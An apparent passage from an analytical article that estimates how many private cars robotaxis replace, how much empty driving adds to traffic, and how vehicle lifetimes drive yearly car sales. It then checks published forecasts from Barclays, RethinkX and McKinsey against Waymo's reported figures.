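Sharing rides with strangers raises the ratio by 60% with the metro and by nearly 80% without it. The headline figure depends on this sharing, but only 16.1% of adults in the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey would be comfortable riding with strangers in a self-driving car.

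The ratios also assume that Lisbon started with 203,000 cars, which is doubtful. The study lists 565,000 residents and 217 cars per 1,000 residents, which implies about 123,000 cars. Its figures of 30 kilometres a day for each private car and 3.8 million kilometres a day for all cars together imply about 127,000. The study's total for on-street and off-street parking spaces is also exactly 203,000.

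Many of the extra cars could belong to commuters from the suburbs. The simulation covers only the 1.2 million daily trips that stay inside the city, out of more than 5 million in the metropolitan area. A robotaxi that never leaves Lisbon can't replace the car of someone who drives in from a suburb. With 123,000 cars as the starting point, the highest ratio in the table falls from 9.6 to 5.8 and the lowest from 4.4 to 2.7.

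Fagnant and Kockelman's 15-mile limit causes a similar problem. A car's owner may use it mostly for short trips but keep it for the long ones. A local fleet then takes over most of the car's trips without replacing the car.

### When only some people switch

The International Transport Forum also tested a partial switch. Robotaxis took a random half of the trips that people did not make on foot or by metro, and ordinary cars took the rest. With the metro, the total number of cars fell to 78% of the starting figure if people shared rides and 82% if they didn't. Without the metro, it rose to 102% with shared rides and 107% without them.

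Much of this is because the simulation had no buses, and half of the people who would have taken them ended up in ordinary cars. Private cars' share of all trips therefore fell only from 48% to 35% with the metro, and to 46% without it. A city that kept its public transport would probably lose more cars than in these scenarios. They are still a useful warning about a service that draws many of its riders from buses and trains, because those riders add to the number of robotaxis needed without giving up a car.

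Most fleet simulations also fix the number of trips in advance. In *A regional cost-benefit analysis of replacing motorized modes*, for example, Fernandes, Santos and colleagues (2025) assume that people travelling between towns in central Portugal accept whatever vehicle the company sends. They also include no spare vehicles to cover breakdowns. If only 85% of a fleet were available, it would have to be about 18% larger.

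A newer simulation of Austin lets riders and the robotaxi operator respond to each other. *A Tool for Complex System Dynamics Using Shared-Fleet-Size Feedbacks* (Su, Gurumurthy and Kockelman, 2025) models a six-county region of 1.8 million people. Cruise, General Motors's former robotaxi company, partly funded the work. In the model, more vehicles shorten waits and attract riders but also cost money, so the operator adds them only while it makes a profit and the fleet is busy enough. The wait for a free vehicle is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the fleet in use, so waits are five times as long when 90% of the fleet is in use as when 50% is.

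| | Larger fleet | Smaller fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 15,000 | 6,875 |
| Trips served in a day | 418,767 | 197,259 |
| Pickups per vehicle | 29.0 | 30.7 |
| Miles per vehicle | 189 | 198 |
| Share of miles driven empty | 25% | 25% |
| Average wait | 9.9 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

Su and colleagues do not report a replacement ratio. A robotaxi with 30.7 pickups a day would serve about as many trips as ten private cars making 3.05 trips each. But the simulation lets people choose how to make each trip and does not model whether they would sell a car, so one robotaxi could replace far fewer than ten.

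Vehicles in the larger fleet were no more productive than those in the smaller one. Lin, Zhang and Kondor (2026), in *Exploring influential factors of fleet and parking management*, found much the same in simulations based on taxi trips in central Chengdu, Shanghai and Manhattan, where 1% more demand required about 1% more vehicles. Fleets could be smaller where as many trips ended in an area as began there. A forecast that each robotaxi will replace more cars as robotaxis spread therefore needs a reason other than fleet size, such as more shared rides or demand spread more evenly over the day.

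### Why a ratio of 10 does not mean 90% fewer cars

The ratio applies only to the cars that households give up. If *R* is the replacement ratio, the net fall in the number of cars is

cars given up × (1 − 1/*R*)

In the invented region used earlier for give-up rates, households gave up 91,000 of their 1.4 million cars, or 6.5%. If each robotaxi replaced 10 of those cars, the region would need 9,100 robotaxis and would have 81,900 fewer vehicles, a fall of 5.9%. The number of vehicles would fall by 90% only if every household gave up every car.

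| Share of private cars given up | Net fall at a ratio of 3 | At 6.8 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 100% | 67% | 85% | 90% |

The total number of vehicles depends much more on the share of cars given up than on the ratio, at least when the ratio is above about 3. The ratio still matters to anyone who builds or finances robotaxis, because a fleet at a ratio of 3 is more than three times as large as one at a ratio of 10. It also affects yearly car sales, since busy robotaxis wear out sooner than private cars.

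### Waymo's rides and miles per vehicle

Waymo's results can be used to check the simulations. In June 2026, according to Axios, Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week with 3,500 vehicles, or about 20 rides a day per vehicle. That is a little over half the figure in Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation and two thirds of the figure in the 2025 Austin simulation. Using Fagnant and Kockelman's conversion of 3.05 trips a day per private car, each Waymo vehicle would replace 6.7 private cars.

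Comparing miles gives a much lower answer. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) lists more than 1,200 Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and a few dozen in San Diego at the start of September. Hubbard reports that the company's California fleet drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter. At that rate, a fleet of 2,100 to 2,300 vehicles would average 58,000 to 63,000 miles per vehicle a year.

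This estimate is rough, because the fleet was growing during the quarter and the published counts are minimums. But it agrees well with Waymo's national total of 50.7 million miles in the second quarter, which works out to about 58,000 miles a year for each of its 3,500 vehicles.

Waymo vehicles in California had a passenger aboard for just over half of their miles, or 30,000 to 33,000 miles a year per vehicle. An average private car covers 10,000 miles a year, so one Waymo vehicle covers as much passenger distance as only about three private cars.

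The two figures differ because Waymo's rides average only 4.25 miles. A household that gives up a car has to replace its long trips too, so the mileage figure is the safer guide unless people make those trips by train or in a rented car. Both figures also assume that every ride replaces a trip in a private car. Many Waymo riders would otherwise have taken an Uber or a bus, or not travelled, so they could have given up far fewer than three cars per Waymo vehicle.

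On the other hand, today's fleets may be less productive than mature ones. Waymo vehicles in California waited about 18 minutes between rides at the end of 2025, down from an average of 28.6 since the service began, according to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026). If a ride takes about 16 minutes, 20 rides and the gaps between them fill only about 11 hours of the day. Charging, cleaning and quiet nights presumably account for much of the rest. More daytime riders could fill some of the gaps, but extra rush-hour riders would require more vehicles.

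For a service without shared rides, a range of 3 to 7 is easier to defend on this evidence than 10 or more.

### Nearly half of the miles are empty

California requires robotaxi companies to divide their miles into three groups: those driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger aboard. Abdelhalim added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips. The cars carried a passenger for only 53.6% of those miles and were empty for the rest.

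The share of miles driven with a passenger rose quickly from 36% in the first month, then levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Empty driving fell from 5.1 miles per trip to about 2.8 by the end of 2025. The share of miles spent driving to pickups fell slowly as the fleet grew, probably because a vehicle was more often nearby. Driving without a ride assigned showed no clear trend, and there is less reason to expect growth alone to reduce it.

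Hubbard reports that the share of Waymo's miles driven empty rose from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third. In the third quarter, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Empty miles per ride rose from about 2.8 to 3.9, which undid nearly half of the improvement since August 2023.

Hubbard suggests three possible causes. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, which was weak in July and August. Waymo may have been sending vehicles into areas where it planned to open. Or it may have positioned them poorly while freeway service was only partly back after a pause of more than two months. Monthly figures could help separate these explanations. If weak demand was the main cause, the empty share should have dropped in September, when rides reached a record 1.53 million.

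### What empty miles mean for traffic

If a robotaxi ride replaces a private car trip of the same length, only the robotaxi's empty driving adds traffic. The next table shows what would happen if a tenth of all car travel moved to robotaxis, with no shared rides and no new trips.

| Source of the empty share | Miles driven empty | Vehicle miles per mile ridden | Change in total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
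| Fagnant and Kockelman, simulation | 10% | 1.11 | +1.1% |
| Su and colleagues, simulation | 25% | 1.33 | +3.3% |
| Waymo in California, second quarter of 2026 | 41.1% | 1.70 | +7.0% |
| Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | 47.9% | 1.92 | +9.2% |

A forecast based on the older simulation would therefore predict about an eighth of the extra traffic that Waymo's latest figures imply. Larger fleets may do better than Waymo has so far, but Waymo has not come close to 25% in three years of service.

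The effect on traffic also depends on how people travelled before. Abdelhalim cites research showing that Uber and Lyft cars drive more than 40% of their miles empty, so a robotaxi that replaces one of them adds only about 15% more miles for that trip at Waymo's third-quarter rate. A robotaxi that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds all of its miles. In Lisbon, carrying former bus passengers accounted for around 30% of all vehicle kilometres with shared rides and nearly 50% without them.

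More people in each vehicle could offset the empty driving, but Waymo's trips in California carried only 1.4 passengers on average. The average falls to about 0.75 people per vehicle mile when empty miles are included. Fagnant and Kockelman give a national average of 1.67 for private vehicles.

Traffic can get heavier even with fewer cars. In the Lisbon scenario with no metro and no shared rides, 23% fewer cars were on the move in the morning peak, but together they drove twice as far. Traffic increased most, proportionally, on small streets, because robotaxis pick people up and drop them off there. At 8 a.m., traffic took up 36% of the capacity of local roads, compared with 17% before. Even with shared rides and the metro, it took up 22%.

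Neither the International Transport Forum nor Spieser and colleagues simulated how vehicles slow one another down. If the extra driving caused congestion, trips would take longer and the company would need more vehicles to carry the same number of riders, which would add still more traffic.

Robotaxis currently drive too few miles to affect national traffic, though they may noticeably affect some streets in a city with over a thousand of them. A company could reduce empty driving by parking its vehicles between rides instead of sending them to wait where it expects demand. When Fagnant and Kockelman simulated this, the extra travel from empty driving fell from 10.7% to 4.9%, but nearly ten times as many riders had to wait five minutes or more. A company that competes on waiting times will probably choose the extra driving unless the city charges it for empty miles.

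## Turning the number of vehicles into yearly car sales

A country that switched to robotaxis could have far fewer vehicles and still buy about as many new ones each year. Suppose two robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year replace ten private cars that each drove 10,000. The total distance is the same, so if every vehicle lasts the same number of miles, the robotaxis will require as many new vehicles each year, on average, as the private cars did. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), a review of research, concludes from Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation that carmakers may build as many vehicles as before, because heavier use shortens a shared vehicle's life.

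### The steady state

In a steady state, the number of vehicles is constant and people buy new ones only to replace those that leave the road. Yearly sales then equal the number of vehicles divided by the years each one lasts. A vehicle's life in years is its lifetime mileage (the miles it covers before its owner scraps it) divided by the miles it covers each year. Putting the two together gives:

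yearly sales = vehicle miles ÷ lifetime mileage

A forecaster can estimate long-run yearly car sales by dividing the total miles vehicles travel each year by the average vehicle's lifetime mileage. The number of vehicles cancels out of this calculation, though it does affect parking.

Dividing the 3 trillion miles driven in the United States each year by the 16 million vehicles sold implies a lifetime of 187,500 miles per vehicle, or almost 19 years at 10,000 miles a year. Mobility Global's *U.S. VEHICLE SALES UNLIKELY TO REGAIN PRE-PANDEMIC LEVELS THIS DECADE* (2026) forecasts similar sales of 16.1 million for 2026.

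The true lifetime mileage is probably somewhat higher, because some sales add to the growing number of American vehicles instead of replacing scrapped ones. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million vehicles and a scrappage rate of 4.5% a year. That is about 13 million vehicles scrapped, compared with over 16 million new vehicles registered in 2024. Dividing 3 trillion miles by 13 million gives 231,000 miles, which is too high because most of the vehicles now being scrapped date from years when fewer were on the road.

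The average age of cars in use understates how long cars last. A Toyota executive put that average at a record 13 years in December (Kirchner, 2026, *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*), but most of those cars have years left. A forecaster who treated 13 years as a car's full lifetime would get 130,000 miles per car and expect Americans to buy 23 million cars a year.

The next table applies the formula to an extreme case in which all US car travel moves to robotaxis. Except in the last two rows, robotaxis drive 3 trillion miles with passengers, the distance cars cover now.

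| | Vehicle miles | Sales if vehicles last 187,500 miles | 300,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of miles empty | 3.75 trillion | 20.0 million | 12.5 million | 7.5 million |
| 46% of miles empty | 5.56 trillion | 29.6 million | 18.5 million | 11.1 million |
| 20% empty, and shared rides put 25% more people in each occupied vehicle | 3.00 trillion | 16.0 million | 10.0 million | 6.0 million |
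| 20% empty, and people travel 20% further | 4.50 trillion | 24.0 million | 15.0 million | 9.0 million |

From 2023 to 2025, an average of about 46% of Waymo's miles in California were empty. At that rate, robotaxis would have to last 347,000 miles to keep car sales at 16 million a year. If 20% of their miles were empty, they would have to last 234,000 miles.

The same formula applies to private self-driving cars. The hypothetical couple who shared one self-driving car instead of owning two would drive 67% further, so they would wear out cars 67% faster, unless the shared car lasted for more miles than their old ones.

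### What age and mileage do to a car

A car driven more each year would probably last more miles, because cars wear out partly through use and partly through age. In *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior*, Bento, Roth and Zuo assume that owners scrap a vehicle when repairing and operating it costs more than the vehicle is worth to them. They estimate that the average life of an American passenger car rose from 12.2 years in the 1970s to 15.6 in the 2000s.

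In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem used US registration records from 1999 to 2009 to calculate how many vehicles of each age disappeared each year.

| Age in years | Share scrapped in a year | Average used value, 2009 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | $19,305 |
| 5 | 1.7% | $11,332 |
| 10 | 4.0% | $4,960 |
| 15 | 10.3% | $2,668 |
| 19 | 14.4% | $1,968 |

At those rates, just under half of a year's new vehicles would still be on the road after 16 years. Vehicles have lasted longer since then. Greene and Leard (2024), in *Trends in scrappage and survival of U.S. light-duty vehicles*, put the median life in 2020 at about 17 years for passenger cars, 20 for sport utility vehicles and vans, and 25 for pickups. At 10,000 miles a year, that is 170,000 to 250,000 miles over a vehicle's life, which fits the estimates from sales and scrappage.

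Suppose any car lasts 20 years or 300,000 miles, whichever comes first. A private car driven 10,000 miles a year would last 20 years and cover 200,000 miles. A robotaxi driven 60,000 miles a year, roughly what Waymo's do, would reach 300,000 miles in five years, before it had much time to rust. *Does car sharing reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* (2019) cites a similar suggestion from 1998 about shared cars. But it notes that nobody had published lifetime mileages for such cars, so it models three scenarios, including one in which heavy use does not raise lifetime mileage.

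Robotaxis would last fewer miles on average than they are designed for, because crashes would destroy some of them early. Each year 1.6% of two-year-old cars disappear, and few cars that age are worn out. If crashes explain these losses and the cars are driven 12,000 miles a year, one car is lost for every 750,000 miles driven. At that rate, robotaxis that could otherwise last 500,000 miles would average only about 365,000. If they crashed half as often, they would average about 425,000.

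### Evidence from robotaxis, taxis and batteries

Robotaxi fleets are too young to show whether their vehicles will last 300,000 miles. By mid-2026, Waymo had driven only about 78,000 unsupervised miles for each vehicle in its fleet, though a few vehicles may have gone much further.

Pony.ai designed its latest robotaxi to last 600,000 kilometres, or 373,000 miles, according to the website Live in the Future. If every robotaxi lasted that long, sales in the first two rows of the sales table would be 10.1 million and 14.9 million a year. That distance is a design target, though, and a vehicle driven 60,000 miles a year would need more than six years to reach it.

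Taxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers are the closest comparison for robotaxis, since they also cover long distances in a few years. A forecast needs the average lifetime mileage of every car a company bought, including those it lost early, so one taxi's exceptional odometer reading can be misleading. A car's mileage when it stops being a taxi can also be too low, because the company may sell it to a household that drives it for several more years. A robotaxi without a steering wheel, however, has few possible second owners and may go straight from the fleet to the scrapyard.

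LSE's *Battery-powered electric vehicles now match petrol and diesel counterparts for longevity* (2025) reports that battery-electric cars in Britain last 18.4 years on average and cover up to 124,000 miles. The research behind it, *The closing longevity gap between battery electric vehicles and internal combustion vehicles* (2025), found that newer models last about as long as other cars even with heavier use. But hardly any electric cars were 18 years old in 2025, so the average is largely a projection. Also, 124,000 miles over 18.4 years is only about 6,700 miles a year, and a busy robotaxi would cover that distance in just over two years.

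A robotaxi with a range of 300 miles needs the equivalent of 1,000 full charges to travel 300,000 miles and about 1,700 to travel 500,000. If the battery wears out first, the company can replace it and keep the car. A $10,000 battery that kept the car running for another 200,000 miles would cost 5 cents a mile. A new $35,000 robotaxi that lasted 300,000 miles would cost nearly 12 cents a mile, so replacing the battery would be cheaper as long as the rest of the car was sound.

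Advances in sensors and computers could make a robotaxi obsolete before it wears out. Live in the Future reports that Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle has 42% fewer sensors than the one before, and that Pony.ai cut the cost of parts by 70% in its seventh generation. A lower price for new vehicles doesn't justify scrapping one the company has already paid for. Lower running costs, better safety, or the end of software support for the old computer might, but even then the company could fit new equipment to the old car. If the company replaced its vehicles every four years, each would cover about 240,000 miles, however durable its body was. At that rate, if all travel were in robotaxis and 20% of miles were driven empty, sales would be 15.6 million a year, almost the same as now.

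A lifetime of 300,000 miles is easier to defend as a central estimate than 500,000. Even the lower figure would require robotaxis to last many more miles than today's average car, and no fleet has yet shown that they do.

### Sales during the transition

The steady-state formula works only once the number of vehicles has settled. In any single year:

sales = vehicles scrapped + change in the number of vehicles

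(This ignores trade in used cars with other countries.) Sales and scrappage can differ by a lot for a year or more. WardsAuto's *U.S. Scrappage Rate Grows as More Cars Junked, Fewer Sold* reports that Americans scrapped 14.8 million vehicles in the 15 months to September 2009 and registered only 13.6 million new ones. The country was in recession, and the government was paying people to trade in old cars to be scrapped. A later shortage of computer chips made new cars scarce, so owners kept their old ones longer and the scrappage rate fell to 4.2%, the lowest in 20 years, according to CBT News.

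Fleets buy more vehicles each year while they are growing than they do afterward. Waymo's plan to reach 20,000 robotaxis requires about 16,000 new ones in little more than a year. Once the fleet stops growing, it will need only 4,000 a year to replace vehicles that last five years. A carmaker that sized a factory for the growth period would then have far too much capacity.

Private sales, by contrast, fall furthest while households are giving up cars. In the invented example below, households give up 30 million cars, a tenth of the total, over five years, and 6.25 million robotaxis replace them. The robotaxis last five years and drive 20% of their miles empty. For simplicity, the number of private cars was steady before the change.

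| Millions a year | Before | During the five years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars scrapped | 16.0 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Change in the number of private cars | 0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| Private cars sold | 16.0 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Robotaxis sold | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Total sales** | **16.0** | **11.25** | **15.65** |

Total sales are 30% lower for five years, a slump severe enough to bankrupt a carmaker, but only 2% lower in the long run. A forecast based only on the long-run figure would miss the slump, and extrapolating from the slump would wrongly suggest that the car market was disappearing. If the same change took 20 years, the number of private cars would shrink by only 1.5 million a year and the slump would be much milder.

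Scrappage would probably change too. If owners scrapped 19 million cars a year instead of 16 million during those five years, private sales would be 13 million, because early scrapping would account for half of the fall in the number of cars. If they kept old cars longer and scrapped only 13 million, private sales would have to fall to 7 million for the number of cars to fall as fast.

Recent history suggests that owners may well keep their existing cars. Aftermarket Matters' *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) estimates that US scrappage rates were about a fifth lower between 2015 and 2025 than in the previous 15 years, which kept about 22 million vehicles from being scrapped. *What Makes You Hold on to That Old Car?* (2022) found that the longer a household has had a vehicle, the more likely it is to keep it. Leases, which end on a fixed date, made up 31% of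 new-car transactions when that study appeared. Robotaxis may therefore reduce new leases well before they lead many owners of 15-year-old cars to give up those cars.

Postponed purchases can also distort yearly sales figures. If a tenth of one year's buyers waited until the next, sales would drop by 1.6 million and then recover.

### How cheaper used cars would slow the shift

If millions of households sell their cars, used-car prices will fall. Some owners will then scrap cars they would otherwise have repaired. Economists measure this response with the scrap elasticity, the percentage change in the scrappage rate when used prices rise by 1%. Jacobsen and van Benthem estimate it at about −0.7, and Bento and colleagues at about −0.4. A 10% fall in used prices would raise the scrappage rate by roughly 7% on the first estimate and 4% on the second.

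Neither response is large enough to clear a big surplus easily. In the example above, suppose new-car sales stayed at 16 million a year and scrappage had to rise from 16 million to 22 million a year to remove the unwanted cars. Used prices would have to fall by about 37% if the elasticity is −0.7, or 55% if it is −0.4. Both elasticity estimates come from much smaller price changes, so these figures are only rough.

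Cheaper used cars would also encourage people to keep owning one. Suppose a household can buy a used car for $15,000 that will be worth nothing in five years. Depreciation is $3,000 a year, insurance and fees are $2,000 a year, and running costs are 37 cents a mile. If robotaxis charge $1 a mile, owning the car is cheaper for anyone who drives more than 7,900 miles a year. If used prices fall by 37%, that threshold drops to 6,200 miles, so someone who drives 7,000 miles a year and would have switched to robotaxis would now save money by buying the car. A household that already owns such a car would get $5,550 less for selling it, which is another reason to keep it.

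The same fall in used-car prices makes new cars more expensive to own, because buyers can expect less when they sell them. If the expected resale value after five years fell by $5,000, AAA's average new car would cost $1,000 more a year. At a fare of $1 a mile, the break-even point would rise from 12,000 to 13,400 miles a year. Some buyers would switch to robotaxis, and others would buy cheap used cars instead. New-car sales could therefore fall quickly while the number of cars on the road fell slowly.

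This slowing effect would be weak at first. Used cars can move to other states, so a surplus from a few cities with good robotaxi service would hardly affect prices in a country with 300 million vehicles. Exports could absorb some of a larger surplus, although they averaged only 390,000 a year in the decade that Jacobsen and van Benthem studied. Prices would fall substantially only once households across much of the country were giving up cars. A forecast based on early rates of change in the first cities would then overestimate the pace of change.

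### Spotting mistakes in a sales forecast

Dividing a forecast's yearly vehicle miles by its yearly sales gives the lifetime mileage per vehicle that it implies. This check exposes several common mistakes in long-run forecasts.

One method is to cut sales in proportion to the number of vehicles. If all travel moved to robotaxis that covered 60,000 miles a year, with 20% of miles empty, the country would need 62.5 million vehicles, 79% fewer than now. Cutting sales by 79% as well would leave 3.3 million a year. But to cover the 3.75 trillion miles driven each year, each vehicle would then have to last more than 1.1 million miles, six times the current figure. Estimates that cut the number of cars and the number of sales by the same percentage are therefore suspect.

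Forecasters who ignore empty miles, which robotaxis drive without passengers, predict too few sales. If all travel were in robotaxis that last 300,000 miles, they would predict sales of 10 million a year, instead of 12.5 million if 20% of miles are empty or 18.5 million if 46% are. The implied lifetime mileage would still look normal, because the error is in the number of miles driven. Using the same mileage figure for passengers and vehicles is a sign of this error.

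A forecast's annual mileage and years in service can each look ordinary but together imply a very long vehicle life. A robotaxi that covers 60,000 miles a year for 12 years has to last 720,000 miles, nearly twice Pony.ai's design target. If a forecast gives a lifetime mileage, it matters whether the figure is a design target, the record of one exceptional vehicle, or an average that includes crashes and early retirements. The choice can affect the forecast more than all its other assumptions. With 46% empty miles, a life of 300,000 miles instead of 500,000 adds 7.4 million sales a year, almost half of today's market.

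## Checking published forecasts of ownership and sales

*Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017), a report for the think tank RethinkX, forecast that Americans would buy 5.6 million new cars in 2030. Goldman Sachs expects sales of 10 to 13 million a year if all travel moves to shared fleets. That is about twice as many, though both forecasts are for a country where nearly everyone rides in robotaxis. The gap comes from a few assumptions, which readers can usually find, or work out from the published figures, and compare with what robotaxis have done so far.

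### What to write down

Before looking at a forecast's result, it helps to note the answers to these questions:

- When does the forecaster assume approval, and does that mean a few cities or the whole country?
- What will a ride cost, and is that the fare per mile ridden or only the company's cost per vehicle mile?
- What share of travel moves to fleets, and by when?
- How many people are in each car, and do strangers have to share?
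- How much further do people travel because rides are cheap?
- How many miles do robotaxis drive empty?
- How many miles does each vehicle last, either as stated or as implied by yearly miles and sales?
- Who paid for the work, and who supplied the data? Banks write for investors, and consultancies sell advice to carmakers and robotaxi companies.

### Barclays: one car per family

Brian Johnson, an analyst at Barclays, published *Disruptive Mobility* in May 2015. According to The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Vehicles Displacing Traditional Models Over 25 Years* (2015), it forecast that by 2040, US sales would fall about 40% to 9.5 million a year, and the number of cars on the road would fall 60% to 100 million. General Motors would have to cut North American production by 68% and Ford by 58%.

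Johnson expected households to keep owning cars, but he thought many families would move to a single self-driving car, which would carry each member in turn and drive twice as far as today's cars (Claims Journal, 2015). *Driverless Cars to Disrupt Industry, Benefit Consumers*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, adds that consumers' travel costs would fall by two thirds.

The press reports disagree about dates and about how firm the prediction was. Gardner Business Media's *Ride-Sharing Could Cut U.S. Car Sales 40%* says sales would fall to 9.5 million by 2030, ten years earlier than in the other accounts. It says this timing assumed that most new vehicles would drive themselves in virtually all conditions within ten years, or by about 2025. Korosec's *Uber wins, GM loses when driverless cars rule the road* (2015) describes a thought experiment about life in 25 years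 if nothing changed except that most new vehicles were fully autonomous. Headlines such as The Register's *Driverless cars deal death to Detroit, says Barclays* (2015) omit that condition.

Schoettle and Sivak also assumed a shared family car when they estimated that households could manage with 43% fewer cars. They called this figure an upper bound. Barclays expected household ownership to fall by about half.

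The reported mileage also looks too low. If 100 million cars replaced 250 million and each drove twice as far, total vehicle miles would fall by a fifth, even though shared cars also drive some miles empty. Fleet vehicles that drive much further could make up the difference. If total miles stayed the same and cars lasted as long as the forecast implies, sales would be 11.9 million a year, which is 28% below their 2014 level rather than the forecast 42%. If people drove 30% more, half the increase in the Sacramento chauffeur experiment, sales would be 15.4 million.

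Johnson's starting date was clearly wrong, since Tesla did not begin inviting Americans to buy a Level 4 car until November 2026. Costs have not fallen by two thirds either. By the earlier estimate, a Cybercab costs its owner about 8% less per mile than an average new car, excluding finance and tax. Nobody can yet say whether families with a self-driving car will share it as Johnson expected.

### RethinkX: rides at 16 cents a mile

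Arbib and Seba expected regulators to approve self-driving cars for widespread use in 2021. They forecast that fleets of electric robotaxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of approval. The number of cars would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030. Of those, 26 million would be robotaxis and the rest old private cars. Yearly sales would fall from 18 million to 5.6 million.

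Arbib and Seba's whole forecast depends on price. They expected a robotaxi ride to cost 16 cents a mile in 2021, compared with 65 cents for a new petrol car and 34 cents just to run a car the household had already paid for. Owners would save money by abandoning cars that still worked. Resale values would then collapse and petrol stations and repair shops would close, making life harder for the remaining owners. Arbib and Seba wrote that they knew of no market where a tenfold difference in cost had not led to disruption.

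| | Assumption in 2017 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Widespread in 2021, for cars that drive anywhere | Robotaxis in approved areas of some cities |
| Price per mile ridden | 16¢, falling to 10¢ by 2030 | About $4.60 for Waymo and $3.20 for Tesla in the Bay Area |
| Share of travel in fleets | 95% of passenger miles within ten years | About 1 in 13,000 vehicle miles |
| Miles per robotaxi per year | Ten times a private car's 11,300 | About 60,000 for Waymo |
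| People per vehicle mile, counting empty miles | About 1.9 (implied) | About 0.75 for Waymo in California |
| Total travel | Up 50%, to 6 trillion passenger miles | Too few robotaxis to tell |
| Lifetime mileage | 500,000, rising to 1 million by 2030 | Unknown; Pony.ai's design target is 373,000 |

The 16 cents consists of 6.0 cents for depreciation, 2.9 for maintenance, 2.6 for the booking platform, 1.8 for electricity, 1.3 for finance, 0.9 for insurance and 0.3 for tax, which add up to 15.8 because of rounding. It has no separate allowance for cleaning, depots or remote staff. Arbib and Seba also treat the cost per vehicle mile as the cost per passenger mile for someone riding alone, which leaves out empty driving. If 47.9% of miles are empty, as in Waymo's latest California figures, the cost per passenger mile rises from 16 cents to 31. Their most pessimistic estimate rises from 24.5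 cents to 47, which is more than the cost of running a paid-off car. Even if their other costs had been right, many owners would have had little reason to give up a working car.

Falling resale values would speed up the shift from car ownership to robotaxis only if fares were very low. A robotaxi at 16 cents a mile is cheaper than a used car that costs 34 cents a mile to run, even if the car itself is free. But if the fare were $1 a mile, cheap used cars would slow the shift.

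The forecast also requires more sharing than its headline suggests. For 26 million robotaxis to provide 5.7 trillion passenger miles, at ten times a private car's mileage, each must carry an average of 1.9 people over all its miles, including the empty ones. If up to 10% of household vehicles are in use at once, as Fagnant and Kockelman report, about 25 million of the 247 million cars are on the road at rush hour. With 50% more travel at the same times of day, that would rise to 37 million. A fleet of 26 million could meet that demand only if each vehicle carried more people or if many people travelled at other times.

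As evidence for long vehicle lives, Arbib and Seba cite Tesloop, a Californian company that carried passengers between cities in Teslas. Its first car had covered more than 280,000 miles in 20 months. But Tesloop had only a handful of cars, and its routes included long drives such as Los Angeles to Las Vegas. Tesloop's chief executive is among the people thanked in the report for contributing to it or reviewing it.

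CleanTechnica's *A New Era in Transportation*, a guest article, tried to check the forecast. Its author asked RethinkX for the underlying calculations, but the person who replied did not have them and pointed to similar assumptions that Tesla had made in 2016. The author judged those assumptions plausible, including a vehicle life of a million miles, although the article puts the average at 165,000 miles for a car, 200,000 for a taxi and about 300,000 for a purpose-built London cab. After allowing for empty miles, the article estimates a cost of 27 to 36 cents per mile ridden, and the top of that range exceeds the 34 cents for a paid-off car.

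### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below recalculates the RethinkX forecast for 2030, changing only one assumption in each row. The calculations treat 2030 as a steady state, in which the published figures imply a lifetime of about 525,000 miles per robotaxi.

| Change | Robotaxis | All cars | New cars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 million | 44 million | 5.6 million |
| Robotaxis drive 60,000 miles a year, not 113,000 | 49 million | 67 million | 5.6 million |
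| Total travel does not grow | 17 million | 35 million | 3.7 million |
| 1.34 people per vehicle mile (average private-car occupancy, 20% of miles empty) | 38 million | 56 million | 8.1 million |
| Robotaxis last 300,000 miles | 26 million | 44 million | 9.8 million |
| Fleets carry half of travel, not 95% | 14 million | 199 million | 14.1 million |
| 0.75 people per vehicle mile, as with Waymo | 67 million | 85 million | 14.5 million |

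When fleets account for only half of travel, the calculation assumes that private cars carry as many people as they do now and last 187,500 miles.

The share of travel that moves to fleets has by far the largest effect on the number of cars. That share and the number of people per vehicle mile have the largest effects on sales. Yearly mileage per robotaxi, which Arbib and Seba emphasise, does not affect sales in this calculation. If fleets carried half of travel and averaged 0.75 people per vehicle mile, Americans would buy about 19 million cars a year, slightly more than the 18 million in the forecast for 2020.

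The fare is therefore the most important input, although it does not appear in the table. Arbib and Seba derived the 95% share from a price of 16 cents a mile. McKinsey thinks costs could fall to about $1.30 per vehicle mile by 2035, which would still be eight times Arbib and Seba's figure. At that price there is no reason to expect 95% of travel to switch to self-driving taxis.

### Earlier moderate forecasts

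In a 2016 study of 50 large cities, Bloomberg New Energy Finance and McKinsey concluded that 40% of cars in some of them could be autonomous by 2030. The San Francisco area, one of the furthest ahead, has more than 1,200 Waymo vehicles among millions of cars. No city is likely to reach 40% in four years unless the count includes cars with driver assistance.

Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) of MIT expected widespread deployment without a safety driver to take at least a decade, and longer in rural areas and places with harsh winters. They thought service would spread gradually from region to region. So far they have been right, although a forecast of "at least a decade" is easier to get right than one that names a specific year.

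In 2023, McKinsey's *The future of mobility* forecast that US car sales in 2035 would be about 12 million, 30% below their 2015 level. The forecast does not assume that robotaxis will take over. The report also describes roughly the same sales figure as 12% below 2020, which makes the fall look much smaller because the pandemic had cut sales to 13.6 million that year.

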